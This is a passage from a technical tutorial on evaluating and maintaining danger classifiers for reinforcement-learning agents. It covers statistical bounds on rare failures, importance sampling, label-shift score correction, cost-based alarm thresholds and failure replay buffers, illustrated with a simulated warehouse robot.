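At a danger rate of 0.05%, 200,000 states contain about 100 dangerous ones. With a warning horizon of 20 steps, one failure produces up to 20 dangerous states, so all 100 may come from only 5 failures. The classifier will tend to recognize or miss the states before the same failure together, so they give a less reliable estimate of recall than 100 independent states would.

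Suppose the classifier catches all five failures. Its estimated recall is 100%, but a classifier with a true recall of 48% would also catch all five about 2.5% of the time (0.48<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.025), so 48% is the lower end of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval. A one-sided 95% bound, which allows the full 5% on the low side, is 55%. Treating the 100 states as independent would raise the two-sided lower limit to 96%, which is far too high.

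For the lower limit on its detection rate to reach 90%, the classifier has to catch 36 failures out of 36. At one failure per 40,000 states, that takes about 1.4 million states, and a single miss would raise the number needed. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate because nearly all the states are safe, although the precision of this estimate also depends more on the number of episodes than on the number of states. For quantities without a simple formula, such as the height of a point on the calibration plot, the engineer can resample whole episodes many times and see how much the result varies.

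A policy that sometimes fails can also produce a clean record by chance. If it fails in 0.1% of episodes, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without a failure (0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). So after 3,000 clean episodes, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after a clean record is three divided by the number of episodes. These limits assume independent episodes drawn under the conditions that matter, so testing in a dry warehouse doesn't bound the failure rate on a wet floor.

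### Learning from weaker checkpoints

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tackled this shortage of failures at DeepMind. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester who picked starting poses at random would have needed more episodes than the training itself. (An appendix puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/*p* episodes, where *p* is the failure rate, above 50%. The formula beside it gives about 14%.)

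Their solution was to learn from earlier checkpoints, which fail more often. They trained a predictor on the training log to estimate

*f*(*x*, *θ*) = the probability that an episode starting from condition *x* ends in failure under policy *θ*.

*x* was the starting pose for the humanoid and the shape of the track for a second agent, which drove a simulated racing car. To represent the policy, the researchers gave the predictor a measure of how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, the amount of exploration noise. They left out the start of training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for driving. This predictor covers a whole episode, so it isn't strictly a danger classifier, but the same change of policy affects it.

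To explain why old failures help, they consider an idealized case in which the probability splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *θ*) = *g*(*x*) × *h*(*θ*).

The factor *g* describes how hard each starting condition is, and *h* describes how failure-prone the policy is overall. If an early policy fails 100 times as often as the final one, 10,000 of its episodes contain as many failures as a million episodes of the final policy. Since *g* is the same for both, the predictor can learn it from the early failures. It can't learn the final policy's *h* that way, because *h* depends on how often that policy fails, and it has produced hardly any failures to learn from.

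The predictor can identify the worst starting conditions for a given policy without *h*, because an error in *h* multiplies all of that policy's predictions by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. A danger penalty needs *h* because the penalty depends on the size of the score.

To search for failures, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, over five agents in each task.

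| Task | Guided by the predictor | Random starting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 | 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 33 | 110,000 |

For the humanoid, that cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. These savings apply where running the agent takes much more time or compute than scoring a starting condition.

### Estimating the failure rate from a biased sample

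A search that goes looking for failures obviously can't estimate the failure rate by counting them. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester picks risky starting conditions more often than they occur naturally, and gives each result a weight that undoes the bias:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)) × *C*<sub>i</sub>.

Here *n* is the number of test runs, *p* is the natural frequency of a starting condition, *q* is the frequency with which the tester picks it, and *C*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as the tester has some chance of picking each condition that can lead to failure. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier without shifting its average. Uesato and colleagues show that the noise is smallest when *q* is proportional to *p* times the square root of the true failure probability.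 In practice, they draw a condition at random and accept it with probability √*f*.

The frozen warehouse classifier is good enough for this, even though its scores at the ramp edge are 80 times too high. Suppose a simulator can restart the late robot from any state it visits. The tester accepts an edge state with probability √0.40 = 0.63 and a crossing state with probability √0.50 = 0.71. About 98% of the accepted states are then at the edge and 2% at the crossing, and 1.3% of them are dangerous, compared with 0.05% in an ordinary sample. The weights are 0.041 at the edge and 0.036 at the crossing. The weighted average comes out at 0.05%, the correct danger rate, and reaches a given precision with about 27 times fewer runs than random restarts. A perfectly accurate classifier would need 48 times fewer. (The example assumes that open floor is perfectly safe. Normally, the tester should give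 it a small chance of selection, because any danger there would otherwise go uncounted.)

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. They determined the true rates separately, using 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes.

| Task | Importance sampling | Random sampling | Saving |
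|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 | 11,000 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34-fold |

The researchers also compared 50 humanoid checkpoints from one training run. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the researchers could not use those results to choose between them. Using the predictor, they picked a checkpoint that was more than three times as robust. The failure rate did not fall steadily over training, and the last checkpoint was not a safe choice. A team that measures its classifier only at the end of training can miss an earlier, temporary rise in danger.

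The method is weakest where the predictor scores a dangerous condition too low, as the frozen classifier does on the wet shortcut. The tester then rarely picks that condition, and each failure there carries a large weight. Most small samples contain no such failure and underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, and they suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Their argument about overestimation is less reassuring when the classifier's score also shapes the policy, because training can steer the agent toward the conditions that score too low.

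### Do late agents fail in ways related to early ones?

This approach assumes that the final agent's failures resemble those of its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the factorization does not hold exactly in practice. It fails in the warehouse, where the edge is 0.8 times as dangerous as the crossing early on but only 0.01 times as dangerous later, so no single *g* fits both policies. Their setting is also easier in one respect, because the environment chooses the starting conditions. An improving policy can't change how often each starting condition occurs, though it can change how often it visits each state along the way.

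Their results suggest that general patterns last longer than particular failures. They ran the final agent on every starting pose that had caused a fall in training, newest first. Finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, compared with 33 using the predictor. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of these poses still caused a fall, although the agent could still fall from other poses.

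Xu and colleagues' rerun of old training configurations allows a more direct test. Their published counts imply the following shares.

| Task | Old failures that fail again | Old successes that now fail | Final agent's failures that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid robot | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% | 44% |

The final agent is at least nine times as likely to fail in configurations where an earlier agent failed as in those where an earlier agent succeeded, so old failures are informative. But between 30% and 57% of the final agent's failures occur in configurations where an earlier agent succeeded. Some of that is luck, because each label comes from a single run. For the humanoid, 439 failures turned into successes and 406 successes turned into failures, which looks more like chance than learning. In parking, the corresponding counts were 71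 and 20, which looks like real improvement. Running each configuration several times with both the old and the final checkpoint would distinguish chance from learning.

Useful failures go further back in the training log for some tasks than for others. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained failure classifiers on similar logs. They tried discarding between 5% and 80% of the earliest episodes, reasoning that an agent acting randomly fails wherever it starts. The best share to discard was 50% for parking, 10% for the humanoid and 30% for driving. Even then, precision was 24%, 62% and 25%, respectively, and recall was 17%, 48% and 12%. They chose these settings using labels from the training log, so the figures don't show how well the classifiers would predict the final agent's failures. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative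 Safety Validation* (2020) also found that tests of earlier versions of a system speed up the testing of later ones, but did not establish when this works.

All of this evidence concerns ranking. No study among arXiv preprints from 2025 and 2026 appears to plot a danger classifier's calibration against the checkpoints of a changing policy. Ju and colleagues say that replaying unsafe states helps to maintain calibration, but their main experiments measure the robot's success and reward. *SetGRPO* (2026) has the closest design. It uses a fixed rule to accept or reject groups of a language model's responses for training updates. The paper applies the rule with unchanged thresholds to the same groups at training steps 0, 100, 250 and 500, and finds no abrupt change in the rule's behavior. The rule screens updates rather than predicting failures, but the same design would work for a danger classifier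 if fresh episodes from each checkpoint replaced the fixed groups. The amount of data needed may be one reason for the apparent gap in the literature. At one failure per 40,000 states, collecting 36 failures at each of ten late checkpoints takes more than 14 million states, which is routine in a fast simulator but infeasible for most physical robots.

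## Correcting probabilities and thresholds for a lower danger rate

The easiest response to a falling danger rate is to keep the old classifier and rescale its scores, which takes one multiplication per score and no retraining. Engineers need the same formula when they train on balanced batches, which contain a fixed share of dangerous examples, because the scores then reflect the danger rate in the batches rather than in the agent's actual experience.

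### The odds correction

The derivation is simplest in odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. If *π* is the danger rate, Bayes' rule gives

odds of danger in state *s* = (*P*(*s* | danger) / *P*(*s* | safe)) × (*π* / (1 − *π*)).

The first factor compares how often the state occurs among dangerous steps with how often it occurs among safe ones. Under label shift, where danger becomes rarer but nothing changes within the two classes, this factor stays the same. Writing the rule once for the old rate *π* and once for the new rate *π′*, then dividing, removes it:

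new odds = old odds × (*π′* / (1 − *π′*)) / (*π* / (1 − *π*)).

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula for two classes.

Suppose a classifier trained on batches that are half dangerous scores a state 0.9. That score corresponds to odds of 9, and the batch's danger rate to odds of 1. If the real danger rate is 5%, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0526 = 0.474, which is a probability of 0.32. If it is 0.05%, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0005 = 0.0045, and the probability is about the same. A score of 0.5 from this classifier always corrects to the real danger rate.

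Balanced batches satisfy the label-shift assumption by construction if the engineer samples at random within each class from data collected under the current policy. The assumption is much less certain to hold when the policy has changed, because a danger label follows from the observed state rather than causing it. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note that labels of this kind often record the time to an event and call for other methods, such as survival analysis.

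The same arithmetic applies to alarms. The table shows the results for a classifier with 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate over 200,000 states.

| | Danger rate 5% | Danger rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous states | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 3,800 | 3,998 |
| Precision | 71% | 2.3% |

As the agent improves, the classifier raises about as many false alarms as before but has hardly any danger left to catch, so its precision falls. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that a detector's precision averaged 95.5% over two pools of data in which its target was common, but fell to 18.3% in a pool where the target made up 10.5%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule had predicted. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of failed agent runs had a precision of at least 97%, but 87% of the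 test runs were failures. With the same recall of 63% and false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

### Estimating the new danger rate

The correction requires a value for *π′*, which can be estimated by running the current checkpoint and counting outcomes. If the 100 dangerous steps in the late warehouse record come from 20 separate collisions, the 95% interval for the danger rate is about 0.03% to 0.08%. At such low rates, the corrected scores are almost proportional to *π′*, so they have nearly the same relative uncertainty.

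Counting dangerous outcomes doesn't give the danger rate while a blocker is preventing them. Two standard methods estimate the rate from the classifier's scores alone, and both assume label shift.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with missing data, and treats the labels as the missing data.

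1. Start with the old danger rate as the guess.
2. Correct every new state's score with the odds formula, using the current guess as *π′*.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops changing.

The result is the danger rate under which the new states are most likely. The method assumes label shift, and it needs a large enough sample and scores that were reasonably well calibrated on the old data. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, recommend first calibrating on held-out old data with a method that can shift all the scores up or down as well as stretch them. For two classes, this is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. They also take the old danger rate to be the average calibrated score instead of the observed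 share of dangerous labels. If the two differ, EM estimates a change in the danger rate even when there is none. They prove that the likelihood has no misleading local peaks, a possible problem that Saerens and colleagues had listed.

The second method works from alarms. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new class shares from the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. With two classes, as *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) sets out, the estimate is

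danger rate = (share of states with an alarm − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the recall and false-alarm rate must be the same on the new data as on the old, and they must differ from each other. The old data must also contain examples of both classes.

Both methods become unstable when failures are rare. At a danger rate of 0.05%, the classifier from the table above raises an alarm in 2.0465% of states, and only 0.0475 percentage points of that are true alarms. If the engineer measures the false-alarm rate as 1.95% when it is really 2%, the estimated danger rate doubles to 0.10%. If the measurement is 2.05%, the estimate is slightly negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes roughly 300,000 independent safe states, and neighboring steps of an episode are far from independent. EM has a similar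 problem because small errors in the many low scores add up to more than the few real dangers.

The old data also affect how accurate the correction is. Lipton, Wang and Smola prove a bound on the squared error of their class weights that grows with 1/*σ*², where *σ* measures how well the classifier separates the classes. Even for a perfect classifier, *σ* is only the share of the rarest class in the old data, so 1/*σ*² is 400 if that share is 5% and 4 million if it is 0.05%. This is a worst-case bound and actual errors may be smaller, but it is a reason to measure recall on a record with many failures.

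Published tests don't go nearly that low. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial data with equal classes, then varied one class's share in test sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share was 10%, the lowest they tried, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. More encouragingly, *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) cites a 2008 result by George Forman that adjusted counts can recover the share of a rare class even from a classifier that is often wrong about single cases. That result depends on label shift, though.

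In the warehouse, label shift doesn't hold, and both methods give a danger rate of zero. EM's estimate starts at 5%, falls to 1.63%, 0.71% and 0.34%, and keeps roughly halving at each step. With an alarm at both the ramp edge and the crossing, the early false-alarm rate was 7.4% and recall was 100%. The late robot sets off an alarm in 4.06% of its steps, so the formula gives −3.6%, which Lipton, Wang and Smola's procedure raises to zero. The late robot visits risky places less often than the early robot did even during its own safe steps, so a model that allows only the danger rate to change fits best with a rate of zero.

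### What recent work adds

Newer methods relax the calibration requirement but still make the same assumption about the shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a method that assigns each case to its most probable class, starting with the cases where the classifier is most confident, and updates the class shares as it goes. The method beat EM on two image datasets and needs only the most probable class to be right. It suits image recognition better than rare danger, because no score in the warehouse exceeds 0.50 and counting the most probable classes would therefore find practically no danger.

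Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that calibrating a classifier under shift, estimating the class shares and predicting the classifier's accuracy are equivalent problems, in the sense that a perfect solution to one yields solutions to the others. An engineer who can't estimate the danger rate without labels therefore can't avoid the problem by calibrating without labels.

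A modest number of labels can help much more than a better correction formula. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), correcting one model's scores on a hate-speech dataset without labels cut the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases) from 0.271 to 0.254. Calibrating on labeled development data before applying EM cut it to 0.071. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Unless the type of shift is known, unlabeled data can show that the inputs have changed, but guaranteeing a separate error rate for each class requires a labeled sample of the new data. For a danger classifier, the held-out runs from each checkpoint already provide that sample.

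### Choosing an alarm threshold from costs

Let *p* be the probability of danger, *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of staying silent in a dangerous state and *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of an alarm in a safe one. Silence has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>, and an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

*p* ≥ *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>).

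If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. Much software defaults to a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad, and that is hardly ever true of a danger classifier.

Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different starting points. In his example, a well-known credit dataset assigns the bank a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake with a blocker is to assume that a correct stop costs nothing. If stopping the robot costs 1 whether or not the danger was real, and an unprevented dangerous step costs 100, then a miss costs 99 more than a correct stop. One collision can also follow several dangerous steps, so the engineer has to divide its cost among them to avoid counting the same collision up to five times.

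When the danger rate changes, the threshold on an uncorrected score has to change too, although the threshold on the true probability stays the same. For a classifier trained on balanced batches, a true probability of 0.01 corresponds to a raw score of 0.16 when the danger rate is 5%, and to 0.95 when it is 0.05%. Raising the raw threshold from 0.16 to 0.95 therefore produces exactly the same alarms as correcting every score and keeping the threshold at 0.01. An engineer who leaves the raw threshold at 0.5 when the danger rate is 0.05% is in effect treating a miss as about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

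### Penalties need probabilities, and rankings don't

A blocker can tolerate some miscalibration because its decision depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. But Flores and colleagues point out that if the costs or the danger rate may change, the scores have to be accurate over the whole range where the threshold might lie.

A danger penalty has no such tolerance, because it depends on the size of every score. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling *λ*, so lowering *λ* can correct scores that are all too high by the same factor, but not an error that varies from place to place.

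Human review needs only the order of the scores. If a team can inspect 50 recorded states a day, it takes the 50 with the highest scores, whether the top score is 0.9 or 0.0045. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts the team can handle. The odds correction never changes the order within one checkpoint, because it multiplies all the odds by the same factor. But if the queue mixes states from several checkpoints, each checkpoint needs its own factor, so the correction can reorder the queue.

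### The correction in the warehouse

The frozen warehouse classifier was trained at a danger rate of 5%, and the late policy's rate is 0.05%. If the engineer has found the new rate by counting outcomes, the correction multiplies all odds by 0.0005003 / 0.05263 = 0.0095. At the ramp edge, the odds fall from 0.667 to 0.0063. At the crossing, they fall from 1 to 0.0095, which is a probability of 0.0094.

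| Place | Frozen score | After the odds correction | After scaling to the new rate | True danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp edge | 0.40 | 0.0063 | 0.0123 | 0.005 |
| Blind crossing | 0.50 | 0.0094 | 0.0153 | 0.50 |
| Open floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over late steps | 1.63% | 0.026% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The correction works well at the edge, where the score was 80 times too high and is now about a quarter too high. At the crossing, the score was exactly right and is now 53 times too low. The formula assumes that every danger has shrunk in the same proportion, so the robot's better braking at the ramp lowers the score at the crossing too.

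An overall measure of calibration would not show the damage. The expected calibration error falls from 1.58 to 0.035 percentage points because the late robot spends 67 times as many steps at the edge as at the crossing. But over 200,000 late steps, the corrected classifier predicts about 50 dangerous steps at the edge, where 40 occur, and about one at the crossing, where 60 occur.

The fourth column shows a simpler correction that multiplies every score by the same number so that the average matches the new danger rate. It does only slightly better at the crossing, and worse at the edge. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) explains that matching a known rate never determines the scores by itself, because many transformations produce the same average. For example, the last two columns both average 0.05% and rank the crossing above the edge, but their values for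 the crossing differ by a factor of 33. Choosing between them requires either outcomes from the crossing itself or an assumption about the shift.

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed dangerous step has a loss of 99, the threshold is 0.01. At that threshold, the three sets of scores give the following results over 200,000 late steps.

| Scores used | False alarms | Missed dangerous steps | Total cost |
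|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 8,020 | 0 | 8,020 |
| After the odds correction | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| True danger | 60 | 40 | 4,020 |

The corrected classifier never raises an alarm, and its total loss is higher than the stale one's. This result depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were 124 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.008, and the corrected scores would produce alarms only at the crossing, which is the best possible result. The scores are still in the right order, so a good threshold exists, but the engineer can't reliably find it from the losses and corrected scores.

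With a penalty, the error can also change the robot's behavior. At *λ* = 0.5, the penalty at the crossing drops from 0.25 to 0.0047 per step. If the route through the crossing gains the robot 0.05 of reward per step, the corrected penalty no longer keeps it away. The robot would start using the crossing again, and the danger rate would rise.

### When the correction is enough

The odds correction works for converting balanced-batch scores into probabilities for the same policy. After the policy changes, the correction is enough only if the remaining dangers have all become rarer by about the same proportion. Three checks can reveal when this assumption fails.

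- Under label shift, the corrected scores average to the new danger rate. In the warehouse, they average 0.026% when the counted rate is 0.05%.
- Label shift also leaves AUROC unchanged, as Tasche notes. The frozen classifier's AUROC rose from 0.965 to 0.992. With few failures, a difference of this size could be chance.
- Corrected scores should match outcomes within each place and each type of failure. This is the most informative check, and it can work with very little data. The dozen or so visits to the crossing in 20,000 late steps are too few to measure its danger precisely, but they are plenty to reject a score of 0.0094, which predicts 0.1 dangerous steps where about 6 occur.

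If the third check fails, the engineer can apply the formula to each place using that place's own old and new danger rates. This gives 0.005 at the edge and leaves the crossing at 0.50. For places with too few visits to measure, it is better to keep the old scores until outcomes justify lowering them, because a global correction can remove a warning there that is still accurate.

No correction based on the overall danger rate can find a danger the classifier has missed. The policy exploits the wet shortcut, which the classifier scores at 0.02 although the true danger is 0.30. The overall danger rate has risen to 0.20%, but this is still well below the original 5%, so the correction lowers the shortcut's score further, to 0.0008. Fixing that score requires new training examples from the shortcut.

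## Replaying old failures

The odds correction ruined the warehouse classifier's score at the blind crossing because it applied one overall danger rate to every place. With replay, the engineer instead keeps the early failures from each place and continues training the classifier on them, so the crossing stays in the training data even when the robot rarely goes there. The early failures at the ramp edge also stay in the data, although the robot has since learned to brake.

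### How failures drop out of the data

A replay buffer usually has a fixed size and is first-in, first-out (FIFO), so each new step overwrites the oldest one. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) gives one million steps as a common size. The table shows what a FIFO buffer of 100,000 steps contains when it is full of early or late warehouse experience.

| Place | Early steps | Of these, dangerous | Late steps | Of these, dangerous |
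|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp edge | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Blind crossing | 2,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Open floor | 88,000 | 0 | 95,940 | 0 |

As the agent improves, the number of dangerous steps in the buffer falls from 5,000 to 50. With a warning horizon of 5 steps, those 50 come from only about ten collisions. A random batch of 64 steps contains about three dangerous ones early in training. Late in training, drawing a single dangerous step takes about 31 batches on average, and drawing one from the crossing takes about 52.

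A lookup table would keep its score for the crossing, because that entry changes only when the robot goes there. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), the first version of the intrinsic fear paper, makes this point about agents, and it also applies to classifiers. A neural network computes every score from the same weights, so training on open floor also moves the score at the crossing. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, each example pushes the log of the odds by an amount proportional to *y* − *F*(*s*), the label minus the score. A safe step with a score of 0.01 pushes down with strength 0.01, and a dangerous step with the same score pushes up with strength 0.99. When the dangerous steps are gone, every push is downward, and the crossing's score sinks along with the rest, especially if the network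 represents the crossing and the open floor in similar ways. This loss of earlier learning through new training is called catastrophic forgetting.

In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) deliberately induced this forgetting by training a simulated car on five kinds of intersection in turn, with 10,000 steps on each. Performance on earlier intersections dropped as the car learned new ones when the FIFO buffer held 1,000 steps, but not when the buffer was unlimited. Their experiment only loosely resembles a slowly drifting danger classifier, because their network chose driving actions and the tasks changed abruptly. They also cite a finding by de Bruin and colleagues that is closer to the warehouse example. Once a system succeeds consistently, a small FIFO buffer fills with near-identical steps, and the lack of errors can make learning diverge.

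### Intrinsic fear, step by step

Lipton and colleagues' remedy was to give the classifier a memory of its own. Their 2016 algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent stores every step in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last *k* states into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer.
3. After each move, the agent's Q-network trains on one ordinary batch. The classifier trains on a separate batch, with half the states from the danger buffer (label 1) and half from the safe buffer (label 0).
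4. The algorithm subtracts *λ* times the classifier's score for the next state from the Q-network's learning target. If the next state is itself a catastrophe, it subtracts the whole of *λ*.
5. *λ* starts at zero and rises to its full value over a set number of steps.

Finally, Lipton and colleagues phased in the penalty over a million steps, because at full strength it made learning diverge at the start of training. Early Cart-Pole episodes are shorter than the 20-step horizon, so every state in them counts as dangerous.

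The algorithm never removes anything from the two special buffers. An old failure's share of the draws shrinks only when new failures arrive, which happens less often as the agent improves. This first version also collects safe states only from episodes that end in catastrophe. If the warehouse robot, late in training, passes the ramp edge safely and completes its delivery, the classifier is not trained on that episode. The labeling rule in the 2018 version fixes this.

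### What intrinsic fear achieved

Lipton and colleagues designed the game Adventure Seeker to expose forgetting. A player on a slope earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it climbs too far. An ordinary deep Q-network quickly found a good policy, then kept switching between that policy and one that always moves uphill, and it fell at a constant rate throughout training. With a horizon of 5 and *λ* = 40, all the agents with the fear penalty stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. This *λ* makes the penalty very heavy, since the reward per step is at most 1.

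In Cart-Pole, the ordinary network typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. The better runs with intrinsic fear and a short horizon failed only a few hundred times, and agents with a horizon of 20 also far outperformed the ordinary network. The published curves for both toy tasks average five training runs.

The results were less encouraging in the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent gained points but lost lives about as often as before. Over three runs with a horizon of 5 and *λ* = 0.5, it appeared to lose fewer lives early on and more later. Judged by the number of failures, the method did not work in that game, at least with that *λ*.

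Lipton and colleagues also tried showing old failures to the agent itself more often. These methods did no better than the ordinary network, and Lipton and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that a replayed failure corrects only the value of the final step, and that correction has to pass back through earlier steps, which the buffer may no longer hold. The classifier's labels, by contrast, mark all *k* states before the failure at once. The result comes from small tasks and a few early methods, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of failure replay. *Self-ReSET* (2026), for example, stores the unsafe openings of a language model's own reasoning to teach the model to recover from them.

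The experiments count catastrophes and reward but don't measure the classifier's accuracy, recall or calibration. They also don't compare it with a classifier trained on a single mixed buffer, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from replaying failures and how much from having a danger penalty at all. Cart-Pole has four kinds of failure (the pole can fall to either side, and the cart can leave the screen on either side), but the total count would not show whether the classifier had forgotten one of them.

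The theory in the 2018 version doesn't settle this either. The *λε* limit on lost reward holds only for accurate scores, and batches that are half dangerous produce inflated ones. The appendix's extra term for a changing policy is

*λ* / (1 − *γ*<sub>plan</sub>) × Σ<sub>s</sub> |*ω*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) − *ω*<sub>old</sub>(*s*)|,

where *γ*<sub>plan</sub> is the discount used to train the agent and *ω* is the state distribution. (The original has an integral in place of the sum.) Between the two warehouse policies the sum is 0.16, so with *λ* = 0.5 and a discount of 0.9 the term is 0.79. A smaller *λ* or a smaller change of policy between classifier updates would reduce it. A bigger store of old failures would not.

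### A safety critic with two buffers

Ju and colleagues use the same arrangement for their simulated four-legged robot. They call their model a safety critic, although it learns mainly from recorded outcomes over a fixed horizon, as a danger classifier does. They say the second buffer is there to prevent forgetting, and they also expect it to help preserve calibration.

Each batch takes a fixed 20% of its examples from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one. The discount on distant failures, 0.95 per step, softens this somewhat. If the unsafe examples are spread evenly over a horizon of 25 steps, they carry 69% of the total weight in the loss, and over a horizon of 5 steps they carry 77%. (The list of settings gives a horizon of 5. The experiments on horizon length tried 1, 10, 25 and 50, and recommend 25, which is half a second.)

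A fixed ratio keeps the batches stable, but it doesn't keep the predicted probabilities calibrated. With 80% unsafe examples and no discount, a predicted danger of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of only 1.3% when the danger rate is 5%, and about 0.01% when the danger rate is 0.05%. Ju and colleagues describe no correction for this. Some overestimation may be acceptable to them, since they also combine five models in a way that favors the pessimistic ones.

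After training on flat ground, the robot was tested with noise added to its actions, pushes and uneven terrain. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and no safety filter collapsed even at low noise rates. A learned filter that looks only one step ahead helped, but the two-buffer critic with its own filter had the best success rates overall.

An appendix compares the critic with SafeFall, an earlier predictor of robot falls. On flat ground with pushes, the critic missed 8% of unsafe episodes, while SafeFall missed 17%. The critic also recognized failures an average of 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for SafeFall, but it raised more false alarms (in 7% of safe episodes, compared with 2%). These figures warrant some caution because the same table lists an accuracy of about 62% for both predictors. If the error rates follow their stated definitions, the critic's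 accuracy must be above 90%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the buffers. The experiments vary the horizon, compare a critic that scores states with one that scores states and actions, and compare the whole method with other methods. SafeFall differs in its labels and loss, and it has no ensemble. The tests also change the robot's surroundings after training, which is a different problem from a classifier going stale as the policy improves. A direct test would need few resources in simulation. It would train two critics on the same run, one with the unsafe buffer and one with a single FIFO buffer of the same total size, and compare their recall on each kind of failure at every checkpoint.

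### Which examples to keep, and which to draw

Storage and sampling are separate decisions. Balanced batches fix how many dangerous examples the classifier sees at each update, but they can't bring back a failure that the buffer has already dropped. Reservoir storage is a rule for what to keep. It gives every step so far the same chance of being in the buffer, which Isele and Cosgun write as

min(1, |*B*| / *t*),

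where |*B*| is the size of the buffer and *t* is the number of steps so far. The engineer can implement it by giving each step a random number and keeping the steps with the highest numbers.

In Isele and Cosgun's driving tasks, keeping a reservoir of past experience alongside a small FIFO buffer prevented catastrophic forgetting. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) tested reservoirs of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million steps over a sequence of 900 million steps. All three worked well. Only the smallest led to slightly more forgetting, perhaps because the agent trained too often on the few examples left.

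When danger is rare, one reservoir isn't enough. Suppose the warehouse robot takes 100,000 early steps and then 9.9 million late ones. The whole history contains 9,950 dangerous steps, or about 0.1%. A reservoir of 10,000 steps keeps roughly the same proportion, so it holds only about ten of them. A separate reservoir of 10,000 for dangerous steps would hold all 9,950.

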